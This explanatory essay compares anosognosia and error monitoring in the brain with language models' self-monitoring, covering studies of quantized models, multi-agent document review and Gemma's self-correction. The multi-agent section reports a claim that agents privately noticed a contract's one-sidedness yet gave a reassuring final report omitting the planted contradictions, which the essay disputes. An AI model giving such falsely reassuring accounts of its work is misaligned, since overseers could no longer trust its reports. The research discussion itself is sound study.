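Some people who are paralysed down one side after a stroke insist that they can move normally. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, a patient may say he has just done so. The neurologist Joseph Babinski described this in 1914 and named it anosognosia, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease". The word also covers unawareness of blindness, memory loss and other deficits, so neurologists call this form anosognosia for hemiplegia (paralysis of one side).

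Babinski noticed that anosognosia usually followed damage to the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body. According to *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026), Babinski also thought that some patients might not know they were paralyzed, while others had a motive to deny it. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributes.

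### How doctors test for it

The standard test is an interview that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after an examination has demonstrated it, and 3 if they never admit it. Doctors usually count a score of 2 or 3 as anosognosia. In a later version, the examiner asks patients who deny the paralysis to touch the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand, then asks whether they did it.

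*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives estimates of 15% to 54% for how many patients have the condition after right-hemisphere damage, depending on the test. It usually fades, and *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates of 32% very soon after the stroke, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. Some of the apparent recovery may be patients learning from the interviews which answers the doctor expects. A patient may also acknowledge the paralysis and deny it moments later, or admit that one hand is hard to move but claim to manage everyday tasks without trouble.

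Interviews are also a poor test for people who have trouble speaking, as many do after damage to the left hemisphere. Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2018), in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, used a questionnaire with drawings of two-handed tasks. Patients rated how difficult each task would be for them, and the researchers compared their ratings with a caregiver's. By this measure, 47% of 30 patients with left-hemisphere damage were unaware of the extent of their problem, compared with 49% of 43 patients with right-hemisphere damage. The patients ranged from mildly weak to completely paralysed, so these figures can't be compared directly with the interview results. Still, they suggest that the link with the right hemisphere is weaker than Babinski's successors assumed.

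### Why patients don't notice

One explanation is that the brain fails to monitor movement correctly. When someone decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares the prediction with the feedback that arrives. A mismatch indicates that something went wrong. If the comparison fails, a patient may take the intended movement for a real one. In 2005, Berti and colleagues linked anosognosia to damage in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and this became the main anatomical evidence for the explanation. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) adds some support from five patients who denied that a paralysed limb belonged to them but knew that it was paralysed. Their strokes had spared most of the regions that Berti and colleagues had linked to anosognosia.

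Alternatively, patients may never form the intention to move, leaving no prediction for the feedback to contradict. An experiment by Garbarini and colleagues makes this less likely. They asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one at the same time. The paralysed hand did not move, but the lines came out oval, as they would if it were really drawing circles. The brain must still have been preparing or imagining the circles.

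A failed comparison can explain why a patient thinks his arm has just moved, but it explains less well why he still believes he can walk after weeks in a hospital bed, with doctors telling him otherwise. Pacella and colleagues therefore looked for damage beyond the motor system. They compared brain scans from patients with right-hemisphere strokes, 95 with anosognosia and 79 who knew they were paralysed, and estimated which long-distance connections each lesion had probably cut.

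Anosognosia was associated with disconnections in three networks. One is a premotor loop involved in monitoring movement, another is part of the limbic system, which contributes to emotion and memory, and the third directs attention to important events. The statistical model that best predicted anosognosia included all the affected connections and the damaged areas of grey matter. Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients fail to notice the missing movement, register its importance, or revise their beliefs about themselves.

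The anatomical result is fairly strong, since this was the largest lesion study of the condition at the time. The explanation in terms of beliefs is less secure, because the scans show only where the damage is, and the researchers inferred what each network does from other work. They also inferred the disconnections from the lesions instead of measuring them, a method that *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) calls indirect. But a combination of deficits would help explain why the condition usually fades. In a study summarized in *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, unawareness in the first days depended mainly on damage to the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain) and nearby structures. Patients whose anosognosia persisted also had damage elsewhere, including in the premotor cortex and the hippocampus.

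The third explanation is that patients are protecting themselves from terrible news. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what patients had been like before they fell ill. Relatives reported that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than those who knew they were paralysed. However, relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may remember earlier denials more easily.

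Motivated denial also has trouble explaining how selective the condition can be. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, examined 12 patients with anosognosia. Four were fully aware of their other deficits, such as problems with memory or with noticing things on one side. Five were less aware of the paralysis in their leg than in their arm, and three showed the opposite pattern. Four recognized that another patient in a wheelchair couldn't do things they claimed they could do themselves. A wish to avoid bad news might explain this last result, but it doesn't explain why someone would be more aware of paralysis in one limb than in another.

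### Behaving as if paralysed while denying it

If patients are denying something, some of what they know should show up in their behaviour. Moro and colleagues tested this by watching how the same 12 patients picked up a large, heavy object. A person with two working hands grips both ends, so a patient who expected the left hand to help should put the right hand at the right-hand end. A patient who took the paralysis into account should grip nearer the middle. Five of the 12 showed implicit awareness, meaning their behaviour took account of a paralysis they denied. Three patients became more willing to admit a problem when they tried to do something.

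The grip does not prove that these patients secretly believed they were paralysed, because gripping objects in the middle could have become a habit without any belief about the left arm. They were tested an average of 75 days after the stroke, and by then they had had plenty of practice at handling things with one hand.

Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage a questionnaire and a set of practical tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Patients' answers did not always match how they approached the tasks. But patients with anosognosia tended to approach the tasks as if they could use both hands, so they did not usually show implicit awareness of their impairment.

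The 2018 study by Cocchini and colleagues measured mismatches in both directions, although it tested judgement instead of action. Besides answering the questionnaire, patients judged which of two everyday tasks would currently be easier for them, a one-handed task such as combing their hair or a two-handed task such as folding a sheet of paper. Patients who took the paralysis into account should have chosen the one-handed task nearly every time.

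| Result for 71 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Aware on both tests | 34 |
| Unaware on both tests | 18 |
| Unaware only when rating their own ability | 15 |
| Unaware only when choosing the easier task | 4 |

The 15 patients in the third row overestimated their abilities but chose tasks as if they knew their limits. The four in the last row rated themselves realistically but chose as if they had two good hands. Together these results have the form of a double dissociation, but the evidence from the last row is weak. It comes from few patients, and some of those who failed the choice test were only partly paralysed. A person with a weak hand may sensibly find a two-handed task easier. The two tests also agreed more often than not. An earlier study by Ramachandran had found no hidden knowledge in patients who consistently chose two-handed tasks.

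Other experiments measured hesitation. In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues studied 14 paralysed stroke patients, half of whom had anosognosia. The patients heard or read incomplete sentences and had to hold back the obvious ending and give an unrelated word instead. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slowed more by sentences about paralysis than by other unpleasant sentences. Yet when they rated the same sentences, they denied that the ones about paralysis applied to them. Six of the seven patients with anosognosia showed this pattern individually. Nardone and colleagues had found similar interference in 2007 with single words related to disability.

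King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), a summary of the sentence experiment, concludes that the patients had unconsciously stored information about their disability in memory. The slowing shows that sentences about paralysis had some special significance for the patients. However, doctors and relatives had presumably been asking them about their paralysis since the stroke, and a topic that keeps causing arguments could slow patients down even if they sincerely believed everyone else was wrong.

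There is some evidence for implicit awareness, but it is mixed. In some patients, information related to the paralysis affects how they grip an object or how quickly they answer, but not what they say about themselves. It is much less clear whether that information amounts to the thought "my left arm is paralysed".

### Seeing the paralysis from outside

In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that one patient regained awareness after watching a video of herself. This is surprising if she had already had every chance to look at her motionless arm. The video may have helped because it showed her the arm while she was not trying to move it, so no intended movement competed with what she saw. Or it may have let her judge herself from the outside, as some of Moro's patients could judge other people. We can't tell from a single case which explanation is right, and because the condition fluctuates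 and usually fades, her recovery could be partly a coincidence. A later study by Besharati and colleagues also reported that video replay improved awareness.

Some patients acknowledge their paralysis but seem indifferent to it, a condition called *anosodiaphoria*. Beccherle and colleagues note that people with right-hemisphere damage often minimize their condition, while those with left-hemisphere damage are more often depressed or even overwhelmed by it. Patients with anosodiaphoria resemble EVR, the accountant who could describe the sensible thing to do but did not do it. In both cases the person's report is accurate, but the concern or action that should follow is missing.

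### Asking a compressed model whether it is compressed

Language models usually store each learned weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization reduces this to 8 or 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. *Anosognosia in LLMs* treats quantization as a mild form of brain damage and examines whether models detect it. Quantization changes every computation the model performs, whereas concept injection adds something to its activations only briefly.

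The researchers used several methods to compress four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They asked each version whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, with 240 variants of each question. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Models with 8-bit weights answered much like the uncompressed ones, which were unreliable. Some 4-bit models reported a problem more often, but the increase varied so much between models and compression methods that the researchers did not count it as awareness.

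A probe did far better. It was given activations from the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model reading the same prompt, and it identified the version almost 100% of the time from the first compressed layer through the middle layers. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers describe this as an internal "fingerprint" that the model can't read out.

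But the probe was trained on labelled activations from all three versions, so it could learn how they differed. A compressed model in the experiment had no access to an uncompressed version for comparison. The probe's success shows that the compression is decodable, which is the weakest of the four senses of "knowing".

The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions, to connect the fingerprint to an answer. Within 600 training steps, the models' answers about their own number of bits were correct over 90% of the time, and eventually they were always correct. When the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, so the original three versions had learned to use a real difference in their activations.

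The models had learned to label the traces of a few particular compression methods rather than to recognize compression in general. When the 8-bit models were compressed with methods that had not appeared in training, they always labeled their own weights as 16-bit. Even changing how many weights shared a scaling factor made accuracy drop sharply. The training also made models, including uncompressed ones, more likely to label themselves abnormal.

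The researchers also tried an equivalent of the video. They showed each model an answer it had written and repeated the questions, but this did not help. That is unsurprising, because a probe could barely tell from the text which version had written it, scoring just under 40%. A paragraph from a compressed model usually looks like any other, unlike a video of a paralysed arm, which plainly shows the paralysis.

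Compression also often caused no deficit for a model to detect. In three of the four models, 8-bit compression changed the average score on two general benchmarks by at most 0.2 points. Some 4-bit versions are better candidates for the comparison because they were badly impaired, including one that lost 43 points on one of the benchmarks. But anosognosia is remarkable because most paralysed people know they are paralysed. The study has no counterpart to those people, since none of its models could reliably report its own compression without special training.

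The researchers acknowledge that the causes differ. Patients have lost some ability to monitor themselves, while language models probably never developed the relevant ability. "Anosognosia" therefore describes a mismatch between a system's state and its report without explaining it, and wrongly implies that something has broken. The probe is also more useful than the analogy to a developer who wants to detect compression, because the probe works whether or not the model can report anything.

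### A contradiction that no one reported

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, uses the clinical term anosognosia in a study of systems that divide a task among several AI agents and combine their work into one report. Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In a contract, for example, one section sent all disputes to arbitration and another sent some of them to a Tokyo court. Neither section was wrong by itself, so a reviewer had to compare the two to find the contradiction.

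In one condition, a single agent reviewed the whole document. In the other, five agents each received a few sections, without being told that the document had been divided, and their reviews were merged. Fukui tested ten models, counting Claude Opus 4.7 with and without extended reasoning as two. Each had 160 chances to find a contradiction in each condition. Another model checked the reports against an answer key. These are some of the results:

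| Model | Missed by one agent | Missed by five agents | False alarms by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100% | 0% |

The false alarms come from versions of the documents without the contradictions. Every model that could find the contradictions when working alone missed most of them when the work was divided among agents. The agents' instructions also named sections that did not match the real documents, which might have confused the agents. Fukui corrected this for two documents and tested Opus 4.7 again, without extended reasoning. It found 87.5% of the contradictions alone and 15% when the work was divided, so the mislabelled sections do not explain the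 drop.

An agent that has read only one of two conflicting sections cannot see the conflict, and neither could a person, so none of this requires a clinical term. Fukui also claims, more strikingly, that some agents recognized the faults and let them pass. The agents wrote private notes during the task, and in one run with Opus 4.7, two of them noted that the contract looked mutual but consistently favoured one party. The final report mentioned none of the four planted contradictions, and the agents ended by approving of their work and worrying whether they had been fair to an absent colleague. Fukui calls this anosodiaphoria, because the agents seemed to see the defect without minding it.

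The notes don't support that description very well. They describe the contract as one-sided, but the defects in the answer key are clauses that cannot both apply. Unfairness is a different defect, and an agent can notice it without noticing the contradictions. The notes would have to identify at least one contradiction to show that the agents recognized the planted defects.

Even if they had, a communication failure would be a simpler explanation than indifference. The system combined the work of several agents, so a point in one agent's notes could be lost before the final report. If a nurse's observation never reached a discharge letter, we would look for a communication failure before concluding that the staff did not care. The analogy is also loose because anosodiaphoria is indifference to one's own disability, whereas these agents were reviewing somebody else's contract.

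It is also unclear how often this happens. Fukui tried to count reports that gave false reassurance, but only 17% to 50% of the cases an AI judge flagged were correct, depending on the prompt, and a search for reassuring phrases also failed. The claim therefore rests on a few transcripts. Fukui reasonably says that the term describes a behavioural analogue, not a mechanism, but even the behaviour is uncertain here. A better test would give one agent the whole document, check that its notes identified a specific contradiction, and then see whether its own report omitted it.

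## Error signals in the brain and the correction of errors

Healthy people make mistakes too, and their brains produce a measurable signal when they do. Within about a tenth of a second after someone presses a wrong key, the voltage at the front of the scalp dips by a few millionths of a volt. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity, or ERN. Some of the first people to study it, in the early 1990s, thought it came from a system that detects errors so that the brain can correct them. That idea combines three claims that researchers have since tested separately: people who produce the signal know they made an error, they correct it, and they do better next time.

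### Recording the response to a mistake

The ERN is hard to see after a single mistake because the brain's other activity hides it. Researchers therefore take scalp electrode recordings from many mistakes, line them up at the moment of each key press, and average them. Activity unrelated to the press is positive on some trials and negative on others, so averaging $N$ trials shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. With 20 errors, it falls to a little over a fifth of its original size.

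*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes the flanker task, which many studies use to produce errors. People press one key if the middle letter is an H and another if it is an S, and ignore the letters on either side. SHS is harder than HHH because the outer letters prompt people to press the wrong key. With modest time pressure, people can get over 20% of displays like SHS wrong. They usually notice their errors without being told.

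A second signal, the error positivity or Pe, peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake, further back on the head. The ERN seems to come mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The source of the Pe is less certain.

### Three explanations of the signal

The earliest explanation is that the brain compares the response it made with the right one, and that the ERN reflects a mismatch. One objection is that if the brain had the right response, it should have given it. Experiments that the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s suggest that someone who presses too early may have the right answer a moment later, because people keep processing the letters after they commit to a key. Rabbitt compared this to late votes in a committee that overturn a hasty decision.

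Yeung (2004) explained the ERN without a comparison. After a hasty error, the late evidence activates the right response while the wrong one is still active, and the ERN reflects the conflict between them. Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, simulated a version of this model. If $a_L$ and $a_R$ are the activations of the left and right responses, and $w$ is the connection through which they inhibit each other, then:

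$$\text{conflict} = \max(0,\; -2\,w\,a_L\,a_R)$$

They set $w$ to −3. If the wrong response still has an activation of 0.4 when the right one reaches 0.3, the conflict is 6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72. After a correct response, with activations of 0.6 and 0.05, it would be 6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.18.

The third explanation, from reinforcement learning, is that cells that release dopamine become less active when things turn out worse than expected, and that the ERN is the effect of this on the anterior cingulate. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) notes that the ERN grows as people learn a task and is smaller when they rely on feedback, as this theory predicts. But studies that looked for a direct link between dopamine and the ERN have had mixed results.

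Some findings fit poorly with the conflict account. A negativity smaller than the ERN often follows correct responses. In one study that LoTemplio and colleagues cite, a harder task enlarged this negativity but reduced the ERN. In 2002, Swick and Turken described a patient with damage to the left anterior cingulate who had a weak ERN but still showed a brain response to conflicting stimuli.

Recordings from single neurons also separate errors from conflict. Fu and colleagues (2019) studied 29 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients named the colour of printed words that sometimes spelled a different colour. After errors, firing changed in 34% of the 399 neurons tested in the anterior cingulate and 46% of the 431 tested in the pre-supplementary motor area, a nearby region that helps prepare movements. The change was greatest before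 the patients got any feedback. Over 80% of these error neurons did not respond to conflict between word and colour.

Individual error neurons distinguished errors from correct responses only weakly, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. Fu, Sajad and colleagues conclude in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* that such neurons together generate the ERN. This makes it less likely that the ERN is only a by-product of conflict, though LoTemplio and colleagues think both error detection and conflict may contribute to it.

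### Errors that people do not notice

To separate the ERN from awareness, researchers need a task in which people often fail to notice their own errors. In the antisaccade task, a target appears on one side and the person has to look to the other side, but sometimes their eyes jump to the target first. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people made this mistake on 27.5% of trials and noticed about half of the errors. They immediately corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice, but only 63.5% of those they did. So people don't need to notice an error to correct it, and a quick correction may make the error harder to notice.

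In 2001, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues recorded the ERN during this task. According to Yeung and Summerfield, the ERN was equally large whether or not people noticed their errors, but the Pe appeared reliably only when they did. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011) tested 14 adults on a task where the error was pressing a key they should have left alone. They also found no Pe after unnoticed errors.

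In *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, Shalgi and Deouell (2013) question whether the error-related negativity (ERN) occurs without awareness. One difficulty, as in blindsight, is that people who are cautious about reporting errors may not mention one they half suspect, so it is counted as unnoticed.

In another experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, researchers used money to encourage people to report errors either freely or cautiously. People's reports shifted as if they were moving a cutoff on a continuous scale of confidence. The size of the Pe was closely related to their reports, but the size of the ERN was not.

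A later meta-analysis concluded that the size of the ERN can differ between noticed and unnoticed errors. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020) replies that the ERN still occurs after unnoticed errors, and that whatever produces a large ERN may then make the person aware of the error.

A 2013 study by Charles and colleagues seems to contradict Nieuwenhuis. They flashed a digit, hid it with other symbols, and asked people to compare it with 5. Errors produced an ERN only when people said they had seen the digit. When they had not seen it, they could still judge somewhat better than chance whether they had answered correctly.

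Participants failed to notice different things in the two experiments. In the antisaccade task, they could see the target clearly but did not notice their own eye movements. In the digit task, they did not notice the stimulus, so their brains may never have settled on the right answer. Both results make sense if the ERN depends on the brain having the right answer.

In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that people can be aware of an error without producing an ERN. In their flanker task, people could tell they had made an error even when the middle letter was invisible and they didn't know which key was right.

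Some patients with brain damage can also recognize their errors without a normal early error signal. *Error detection in patients with lesions to the medial prefrontal cortex* (Stemmer, Segalowitz and colleagues, 2004) examined five people with damage that included the anterior cingulate. In one task, four of them had no ERN or a very abnormal one, but patients without an ERN could still be aware of their errors. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) tested seven people with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate and neighbouring areas. Their early brain responses barely differed between errors and correct responses, yet they reported their errors as well as other people did.

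The ERN also depends on areas outside the anterior cingulate. In 2000, Gehring and Knight studied patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. The patients' ERN was about as large after correct responses as after errors. Since this region helps people keep a task's rules in mind, the patients may have lacked a clear standard to compare their responses with.

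There is fairly good evidence, from both patients and healthy people, that people can notice errors without an ERN. The evidence that they can produce an ERN without noticing the error is more disputed, because it depends on how participants decide what to report.

### Correcting the error at once

Rabbitt found that people sometimes press the right key within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the wrong one, and may do so even when told not to correct errors. That is too fast to be a reaction to the wrong press, so the correction must already have been under way. Reporting an error takes much longer than correcting it, and distraction interferes with reporting more.

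Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, separately tested error reporting, error correction and slowing after errors in 19 healthy people and five patients whose brain damage included part of the anterior cingulate. In different versions of the flanker task, participants responded normally, pressed an extra key to report errors, or corrected errors by pressing the other key.

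| Measure | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 43% | 64% |
| Errors corrected | 66% | 68% |
| Time from error to correction | 709 ms | 223 ms |
| Slowing after an error | 54 ms | 24 ms |

The two groups differed significantly only in the time they took to correct an error. All five patients were slow to do so, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for each person's usual reaction time. The patients were as good as the other group at reporting a brief blink of the frame around the arrows, so a general problem with doing two things at once does not explain the delay.

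The lack of a significant difference in reporting is weaker evidence, because only four patients could do that version of the task. A gap of 21 percentage points could be real but too small to detect with so few patients. The researchers also gave patients more time to see the arrows and respond, so that the two groups would make errors at similar rates. They did not record the ERN, so the study links quick correction to a brain region, not directly to the signal.

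In a memory task, healthy people said they were only "somewhat certain" on 70% of the trials they got wrong, while patients did so on 14%. Modirrousta and Fellows conclude that the region helps people anticipate an error as they make it. The comparison is fragile, though, because only three patients and four healthy people made enough errors to be included.

### Slowing down afterwards

After an error, people usually take longer over their next response. Researchers have often treated this post-error slowing as a sign that people are being more careful, and expected a larger error-related negativity (ERN) to produce more slowing.

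LoTemplio and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether the ERN predicts slowing after errors. A 2015 meta-analysis compared people's average ERN with their average slowing and found a correlation of 0.20 across 642 people, so one explains about 4% of the variation in the other. In studies that followed the same people from trial to trial, with 69 participants in all, the correlation was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. In a later study of 874 people, a person's average ERN did not significantly predict their average slowing, but the ERN on one trial did predict slowing on the next.

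A larger ERN may therefore lead to a slower response, but it is much less clear that it leads to a more accurate one. LoTemplio and colleagues list six studies that tested whether the size of the ERN on one trial predicted accuracy on the next. Only one found a significant relationship, in 11 people copying text on a keyboard.

Slowing down after an error may not itself help. Schroder and Moser (2014), in *Improving the study of error monitoring with consideration of behavioral performance measures*, point out that slowing typically correlates negatively with accuracy after errors or not at all. An error is a rare and distracting event, and people may slow down because they are still thinking about it. LoTemplio and colleagues describe one theory in which an error first disrupts performance and improves it only if people have enough time to recover. They also cite work showing that all the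 common methods of calculating slowing are unreliable.

People can improve after an error when they have time. Perri, Berchicci and colleagues (2016), in *How the brain prevents a second error in a perceptual decision-making task*, asked 36 people to press a button for two patterns but not for two others, with one to two seconds between patterns. Their correct presses took 408 milliseconds on average before an error and 445 after one. They pressed wrongly on 4.0% of the trials after an error, compared with 11.1% after a correct response.

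Before the next pattern appeared, activity was higher over the prefrontal cortex and lower over the areas that prepare movements. People with less motor preparation responded more slowly. These changes came after the ERN and Pe had ended, so some other process may turn an error signal into more careful behaviour.

The recordings by Fu and colleagues suggest something similar. Patients were about 64 milliseconds slower after an error than after a correct response, but the size of the ERN inside their brains did not significantly predict how much they slowed. How closely the firing of error neurons matched the ERN from trial to trial did predict it, though only in the anterior cingulate, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Caltech reports that the researchers still hoped to find out how information from these neurons travels through the brain and makes people slow down.

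The ERN may also influence behaviour in ways that studies of speed and accuracy on the next trial miss. In *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors*, the size of the ERN on a trial was related to how people shifted their attention soon afterwards.

### A detector that may be part of the correction

Most of these experiments treat a key press as a single event, but Pfister and colleagues also measured when people released the key. Thirty people had 600 milliseconds to press a left or right key in response to a letter surrounded by irrelevant letters. They held correct keys for 142 milliseconds on average and incorrect ones for only 120, as if they had started to cancel the wrong movement while making it.

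The researchers then divided each person's errors into short and long presses. The average voltage in the ERN period was −4.18 microvolts for short presses and −1.16 for long ones. The ERN also peaked earlier for short presses, at 52 milliseconds rather than 75. If the ERN reflected only error detection, it is not obvious why it would vary with how long people held the key.

In a short keypress, the press and release are close together, so the brain signals tied to each could overlap. Pfister and colleagues used the variation between trials to separate them. Errors differed from correct responses by 10.16 microvolts in the press signal and 1.51 microvolts in the release signal. The analysis counted any activity the two shared as part of the press signal, so it may have underestimated the release signal.

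The conflict model could not explain the brain activity tied to releasing the key. It predicted shorter presses for errors, because the right response inhibits the wrong one, but it produced no separate signal when the wrong response ended. Reinforcement learning does not easily explain this activity either, because people learn nothing new about the outcome by letting go of the key.

Pfister and colleagues conclude that one part of the ERN is related to detecting the error and another to cancelling it. Gehring and colleagues had already suggested in 1993 that the ERN might act as a brake on the wrong response, as Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) note in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*.

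Hochman, Vaidya and Fellows (2014), in *Evidence for a Role for the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, also linked the ERN to stopping the wrong movement. When the wrong response used two fingers instead of one, the ERN was larger but people corrected fewer errors. This is easier to explain if the ERN reflects the effort of stopping a more complicated wrong response than if it is a command to make the right one.

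The evidence for cancellation is still indirect, because Pfister's experiment did not alter the ERN to test whether people then held the key for longer. A separate detector that responded more strongly on some trials could produce both a larger ERN and a quicker release. The part of the ERN tied to the release was also much smaller than the part tied to the press, so most of the ERN could reflect detection.

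If Pfister and colleagues are right, however, researchers may have misinterpreted weak ERNs. People with Parkinson's disease have smaller ERNs than healthy people, usually taken as a sign that these patients monitor their actions poorly. The patients might instead detect their errors normally but fail to cancel the movement, which would fit a disease that makes movement difficult.

### Letting a machine read the signal

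An outside system can use an error signal even if the person's own brain does nothing with it. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review by Chavarriaga and colleagues, discusses interfaces that read error signals from EEG. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had untrained volunteers watch a robot choose between two options. When a classifier detected an error signal in a volunteer's EEG, the robot switched to the other option. If the system misread the volunteer, the robot's new mistake could produce a second error signal, which helped the researchers classify the trial correctly.

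These signals differ slightly from the ERN after a wrong key press, because the person is reacting to something they see a machine do. The interface also has to detect them on a single trial, because it can't average the signals from 20 mistakes before it acts.

Suppose a robot chooses wrongly with probability $e$, and the interface detects a share $h$ of its errors but also raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of its correct choices. If the robot switches whenever the interface detects an error, its new error rate is:

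$$e_{\text{new}} = e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

An interface with $h$ = 80% and $f$ = 20% would lower a robot's error rate from 30% to 20%. But it would raise a more accurate robot's error rate from 10% to 20%, because most of the interface's interventions would turn correct choices into errors.

In the signal detection model used for blindsight, an interface with the same sensitivity but a more cautious criterion could limit false alarms to 2% and still catch about 36% of the errors. The better robot's error rate would then fall from 10% to about 8%. The criterion should therefore depend on both how often the robot is wrong and how clearly the EEG distinguishes its errors.

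The engineers connected the error signal to the correction, so the signal only had to be decodable, and the volunteers did not have to press a key or say that anything was wrong. Engineers could likewise connect a correction to a probe that monitors a language model.

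## Errors a language model can flag but not fix

The robot in the EEG experiment had only two options, so a signal that one was wrong also identified the right one. A language model that detects an error in its answer usually still has to find a better answer. If its final answer is still wrong, the model may have missed the error, detected it but kept the answer, or changed the answer without knowing the right one. These failures need different fixes, but someone who checks only the final answer can't tell them apart.

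*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured each step separately in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took their theory from neuroscience research on how people judge their own decisions.

### Why catching an error may take two signals

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways of being confident. Suppose a person has to say whether some dots are moving left or right. The visual system produces evidence $X$, which varies around −1 when the dots move left and +1 when they move right, with a standard deviation of 1. The person says "right" if $X$ is above zero. In a *first-order* account, the same evidence also sets the person's confidence:

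$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X|}} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

The person may be unsure, but can never conclude that the other answer is more likely, because if the evidence had favoured it, they would have chosen it.

In a *second-order* account, a partly separate signal $Y$ evaluates the choice. Suppose the person has said "right" but $Y$ is −1, and the noise in the two signals is independent. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the odds that "right" is correct are:

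$$e^{-2}\times\frac{\Phi(1)}{\Phi(-1)} \approx 0.135 \times 5.3 \approx 0.72$$

That is a confidence of 42%, so the person suspects a mistake. Based on the signal $Y$ alone, the chance of being right would have been 12%. The choice raises the figure because it provides information about $X$, much as we can infer something about what another person saw from their decision. Fleming and Daw cite blindsight as a case in which evidence influences a choice but not confidence. They cite the ERN, the brain's early response to a mistake, as evidence that the reverse can also happen.

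In a language model, the first signal would be the probability the model gives each token as it writes its answer. Gemma always picked the most probable token in this study, so Kumaran and colleagues argue that it could never detect its own errors from this signal alone. The argument works better for questions with two options than for trivia questions. The most probable of many possible answers may have a probability of only 20%, in which case the first signal alone shows that the answer is probably wrong. Catching errors therefore doesn't prove that Gemma has a second signal, and the better evidence is which errors it caught.

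### What Gemma did with its wrong answers

The researchers asked Gemma 7,227 trivia questions. It gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it its own verdict and asked what it believed the right answer was. Gemma got no outside information at any point.

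Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It could tell them apart to some extent, with a $d'$ of 1.67, but it leaned strongly towards "yes", whereas G.Y. had leaned towards "no". The counts show what happened to the wrong answers:

| Gemma's verdict on its wrong answer | Kept it | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 896 | 328 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 528 |

(The counts imply that Gemma endorsed 69% of its wrong answers, because the study's analyses used slightly different sets of trials.)

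Gemma changed about 97% of the errors it flagged and 27% of the errors it did not flag. Changed answers were right 28% to 40% of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma's most common failure was missing an error, and it very rarely flagged an error without changing the answer. Better detection would still have limited value. If Gemma had changed every wrong answer and a third of the new answers had been right, its accuracy would have reached only about 84%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the errors it missed may be the ones it was least able to fix.

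Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would flag (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.74). This is fairly good evidence that its verdict draws on something other than the signal that produced the answer.

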